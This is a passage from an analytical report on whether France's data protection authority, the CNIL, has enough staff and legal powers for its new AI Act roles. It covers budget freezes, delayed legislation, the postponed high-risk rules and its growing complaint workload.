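Nothing in the staffing figures looks like retaliation. Growth was fastest in 2021 and 2022, and the 2026 freeze covered every authority in the programme. But a government can weaken its supervisor unintentionally by treating it like any other office when money is short. The GDPR requires each state to give its authority the resources it needs to work effectively, but it sets no minimum and allows the authority's budget to form part of the state's. The CNIL would therefore find it hard to prove that six posts were unlawfully few and that ten would have been enough.

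The ten posts planned for 2025 show that longer-term planning has not solved the problem. A modest remedy would be to print each authority's own request beside the government's figure in the finance bill. Rapporteurs already obtain some of these requests by asking, which is how the Défenseur's request for 14 posts became public. Publishing them all would make ministers defend the difference before the vote, although it would not itself create any posts.

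## Whether the CNIL's resources match its AI duties

The CNIL received no new posts for 2026, although it said that AI regulation was adding to its work. How serious that is depends on when the work starts. Much of it has not started, because Parliament has yet to confirm some of the CNIL's AI powers and the EU has postponed the rules that will take the most effort to enforce.

### Four roles, two of them usable now

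In her foreword to the annual report, Denis lists four roles in regulating AI that the government has assigned to the CNIL, subject to Parliament's confirmation. The CNIL shares some of the work with Arcom and the DGCCRF, the economy ministry's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control.

| Role | Can the CNIL use it in December 2026? | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection regulator for AI that uses personal data | Yes, under the GDPR and the 1978 act | No other French authority |
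| Fundamental rights authority | Yes, since 2025, but with little to examine so far | Other public bodies that protect fundamental rights |
| Monitor of prohibited AI practices | No. The bans apply, but the CNIL cannot yet enforce them under the AI Act | DGCCRF and Arcom |
| Market surveillance authority for many high-risk systems | No. It needs a French law, and the main rules start in December 2027 | DGCCRF, Arcom and other regulators, depending on the sector |

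The CNIL has long experience in the first role. If an employer uses software to sort job applications, the CNIL can already ask what data the software takes in, what the employer tells candidates and whether a person reviews the rejections. The Uber case showed that the GDPR also covers software that cuts people off from their work.

As a fundamental rights authority, the CNIL can raise concerns about a high-risk AI system, even one that another regulator supervises. It can obtain the technical documentation that the AI Act requires and, if this does not show whether the system has infringed people's rights, ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests. But developers do not have to produce most of this documentation until the high-risk rules apply, so the CNIL can obtain little of it for now.

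The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025. They cover systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, social scoring, and predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. They also cover scraping images indiscriminately to build face databases, reading emotions at work or school, and some uses of biometrics. The 2026 amendment adds bans aimed at sexual deepfakes, according to *IA*, a lawyer's analysis of the EU deal (Wery, 2026).

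The law firm DWF (2025) reported that the economy ministry published its list of French authorities for AI in autumn 2025. Under that plan, the DGCCRF and Arcom enforce the ban on manipulative systems, the DGCCRF and the CNIL share enforcement of the ban on social scoring, and the CNIL enforces most of the other bans. The DGCCRF also coordinates the authorities. Ariane, which the government created by decree in November 2026, runs the state's own digital systems and is not a regulator.

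The CNIL can still use the GDPR against many of the practices banned by the AI Act, because they use personal data. In October 2022 its restricted committee fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million for collecting photographs of faces from the internet without a legal basis. The AI Act would make such cases simpler, since the CNIL would only have to show that the company had done what the Act forbids.

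Market surveillance is the least familiar role. Denis says the CNIL will cover high-risk systems in biometrics, employment, migration and law enforcement, and its secretaries-general add education and democratic processes. The CNIL would check the product itself. For the recruitment software, this would include checking whether the developer had tested it for errors, documented it properly and made human oversight possible. The CNIL could order the developer to correct the software or withdraw it from the market, even if no candidate had complained.

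The CNIL would also have to certify some systems before anyone used them. When a biometric system for the police or immigration services needs an outside assessment, the AI Act assigns that job to the market surveillance authority. The CNIL might later have to investigate a product it had approved.

The AI Act limited the government's choice of supervisor for AI used in law enforcement, migration and justice, because it requires a data protection authority or another body with equivalent independence. According to an Assemblée nationale document, EU law already defined part of the CNIL's role. The DGCCRF could not have supervised police systems because it belongs to a ministry.

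### The missing French law

The economy ministry's list cannot by itself give the CNIL new powers. *Avis sur le projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation* (Vial, 2026), a Sénat committee report, notes that under a 2017 organic law, only Parliament can define what an independent administrative authority does. France should have settled the division of AI powers by 2 August 2025, so it is sixteen months late.

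On 18 February 2026 the Sénat adopted at first reading the *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne* (2026), a bill adapting French law to many EU texts. In its annual report, published in May, the CNIL described the national scheme for AI supervision as still before Parliament.

The February bill had still not become law on 3 December, according to *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain*, an article in the legal newspaper actuEL DJ. By then the government had introduced another bill, dated 25 November in the official file, Vie publique's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*. The new bill's 52 articles cover the AI Act and subjects as distant from it as foreign investment and environmental crime. Parliament has little time to pass it before the campaign for the spring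 2027 presidential election.

The same delay affects political advertising. The February bill named Arcom and the CNIL to enforce EU rules that have applied since October 2025, and made the CNIL responsible for the use of personal data to target voters. Vial expected that both authorities would need to guide advertisers as well as punish them, because the definition of political advertising is so broad. The CNIL does not yet have its full powers, but it has already published six practical guides and written to the parties.

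The CNIL's restricted committee already handles its sanctions, so it is the body within the CNIL most likely to impose AI Act penalties. It cannot do so yet because its powers come from the 1978 act and Parliament has not extended them to the AI Act. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, well above the GDPR's limits, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches.

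### High-risk rules from December 2027

The EU originally planned to apply most high-risk rules on 2 August 2026. Developers were supposed to rely on harmonised standards, which turn the law's general requirements into things an engineer can test. The standards were late, and the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. A Sénat report describes how negotiators rushed the AI part of the proposal through to beat the August deadline. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to the Sénat's *Proposition de résolution européenne* (2026).

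*Règlement 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act. The rules for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, policing and border control, now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys, now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The postponement does not cover the transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and other generated content, which began to apply on 2 August 2026 (Wery, 2026, *Intelligence artificielle*). These duties are not among Denis's four roles, so they add less to the CNIL's work than the high-risk rules will.

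### Six specialists and their colleagues

The CNIL set up an artificial intelligence service in 2023. When the annual report appeared in May 2026, the service had six people, about 2% of the CNIL's staff, and Denis wrote that it would need more.

Many others at the CNIL also work on AI. The service belongs to the directorate for technology, innovation and AI, which had about 33 people at the end of 2025, or 11% of the CNIL's staff. The directorate's technologists also work in a technical expertise service and the digital innovation laboratory. Florent Della Valle, who heads the technical expertise service, testified beside Denis at the Assemblée nationale in April 2026.

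The legal support directorate has another 19% of the staff, about 58 people. Its lawyers advise on police files, health and employment, all areas where organisations now use AI. A further 18%, about 55 people, work on inspections and sanctions. One of the inspection services covers human resources, health and public bodies, so an inspector examining recruitment software would probably come from that service and ask the technologists for help.

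The CNIL's annual report does not break down staff time by subject, so nobody outside the CNIL can say how many full-time posts this work amounts to. The figure of six leaves out, for example, a lawyer who spends one day a week on facial recognition. Counting all 146 people in the three directorates would overstate the total, since most of their work concerns other things.

The CNIL's output suggests that well over six people contribute to its AI work. In July 2025 it completed its recommendations on how the GDPR applies to the development of AI systems. It also joined a partnership to audit the confidentiality of AI models, released a tool for tracing open-source models, and reviewed a programme in which it had advised public services on AI projects. Castelluccia, the commissioner responsible for AI, adds expertise within the college.

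But most of this output is advice. To supervise a market, the CNIL will need people who can test a system, read its technical file and defend their findings against the developer's engineers. In 2025 it set up an internal working group to learn from existing market surveillance authorities and prepare with the other regulators. The group is a sensible start, but it has to draw on the same staff.

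### The legal standard

The AI Act is more specific than the GDPR about the resources states must give their supervisors. Article 70 requires adequate money, staff, technical resources and infrastructure. It also requires enough permanently available staff who between them understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and technical standards. States must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate.

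Article 70 does not set a minimum number of staff, so having six specialists does not automatically put France in breach. But the phrase "permanently available" suggests that a state cannot rely on temporary contracts, and the list of skills means that good data protection lawyers are not enough on their own.

A published review of the CNIL's staffing needs would help settle whether its resources match its AI duties. In the resources chapter of its annual report, the CNIL asks for more staff without saying how many people the AI Act would require. Deputies proposed an amendment to add at least 40 posts in the 2026 budget, but that figure does not replace an estimate based on how many systems the CNIL expects to inspect or certify.

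### A growing workload

To move staff to AI, the CNIL must take them off other work. In 2025 it received 20,150 complaints but handled 18,123. Organisations notified it of 6,167 data breaches, almost 10% more than in 2024, itself a record year. It also carried out 323 inspections and answered 1,351 requests for advice.

The CNIL received 7,300 complaints in 2016 and 16,000 in 2023, according to *Réponses de Marie-Laure Denis au questionnaire*. Between 2023 and 2025, complaints rose by 26%, while the number of posts rose by 5%. The directorate for complaints has about 39 people, so each had roughly 460 complaints in 2025, or two every working day.

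The CNIL's workload has shrunk in one area, indirect access requests, in which people ask it to exercise their rights over certain state files they cannot consult themselves. It handled 32,262 of these requests in 2025, but about 80% dated from 2024 and concerned FICOBA, the national register of bank accounts. The CNIL no longer handles requests about that register, and it received only 6,999 new indirect access requests in 2025. This should free some staff, although checking a bank register probably takes much less time than investigating an algorithm.

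### The CNIL's case for more staff

Denis argues that the CNIL's duties have grown at an unprecedented rate over two years, mainly because of EU laws, without a matching increase in staff or equipment. The AI Act is the largest addition, but the CNIL also has new work on online platforms, data sharing and political advertising. From April 2027 it must apply new procedures for cross-border complaints under the GDPR, and it says preparing for them already takes a lot of work.

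Her claim is slightly overstated, because the CNIL gained posts in 2024 and 2025. But it is accurate for AI, since none of the 2025 posts went to the technology directorate. The complaint figures also support her wider point that the CNIL's existing work is growing faster than its staff.

The DGCCRF and Arcom will share the work of enforcing the AI Act with the CNIL, and the three could extend their existing agreement on sharing information about online platforms to cover AI. But the CNIL keeps some of the hardest subjects, including policing, migration and biometrics, which the AI Act does not allow an ordinary ministry department to supervise. Sharing the work also takes time. Denis says that regulators still have to build many of the procedures for working together, whereas the CNIL used to have a near-monopoly in its field. No published figures show that sharing the work will save the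 CNIL any staff.

The CNIL's existing expertise is a stronger reason to think it can handle its AI duties. AI systems that sort applicants or recognise faces use personal data, so the CNIL already understands much of what can go wrong. With 33 people in its technology directorate, as well as its lawyers and inspectors, it starts from a better position than most new regulators. Their expertise should shorten training and avoid duplicate investigations, but it does not give them more time, and they also have to deal with a record number of breaches.

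The CNIL began to reorganise its priorities in autumn 2025 because it could not expect its staff to grow in proportion to its work. Every department helped look for improvements, and the CNIL says this has already produced concrete measures. It has not published the hours saved, so the benefit is hard to judge. It can choose to inspect fewer companies, but it cannot ignore complaints or breach notifications to work on AI. If it reprioritises to free staff for market surveillance, the cuts will probably fall on inspections and guidance.

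The government's best answer, and a reasonable one, is that the postponement would have made it premature to create all the posts in 2026. In December 2026 the CNIL has no high-risk market to supervise and no legal power to supervise it, so the staff it will need for that work would not yet be fully occupied. The CNIL also left enough of its 2025 pay budget unspent to cover about eight average salaries, which supports the government's argument.

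But recruitment takes time, as the CNIL's vacancies show, and new specialists must then learn a kind of supervision that hardly anyone there has practised. The CNIL also has to prepare its inspection methods before developers ask what it expects of them. The postponement is therefore a much better reason for the 2026 freeze than for another in 2027.

On the present evidence, the CNIL has enough staff to continue its data protection work on AI, though with growing delays on complaints, but too few to become a serious market surveillance authority. A gradual increase in staff would be enough at first, because nobody yet knows how many high-risk systems France will have or how many will need certification. The 2027 finance bill is the last annual budget that can pay for recruits before the rules apply on 2 December 2027.
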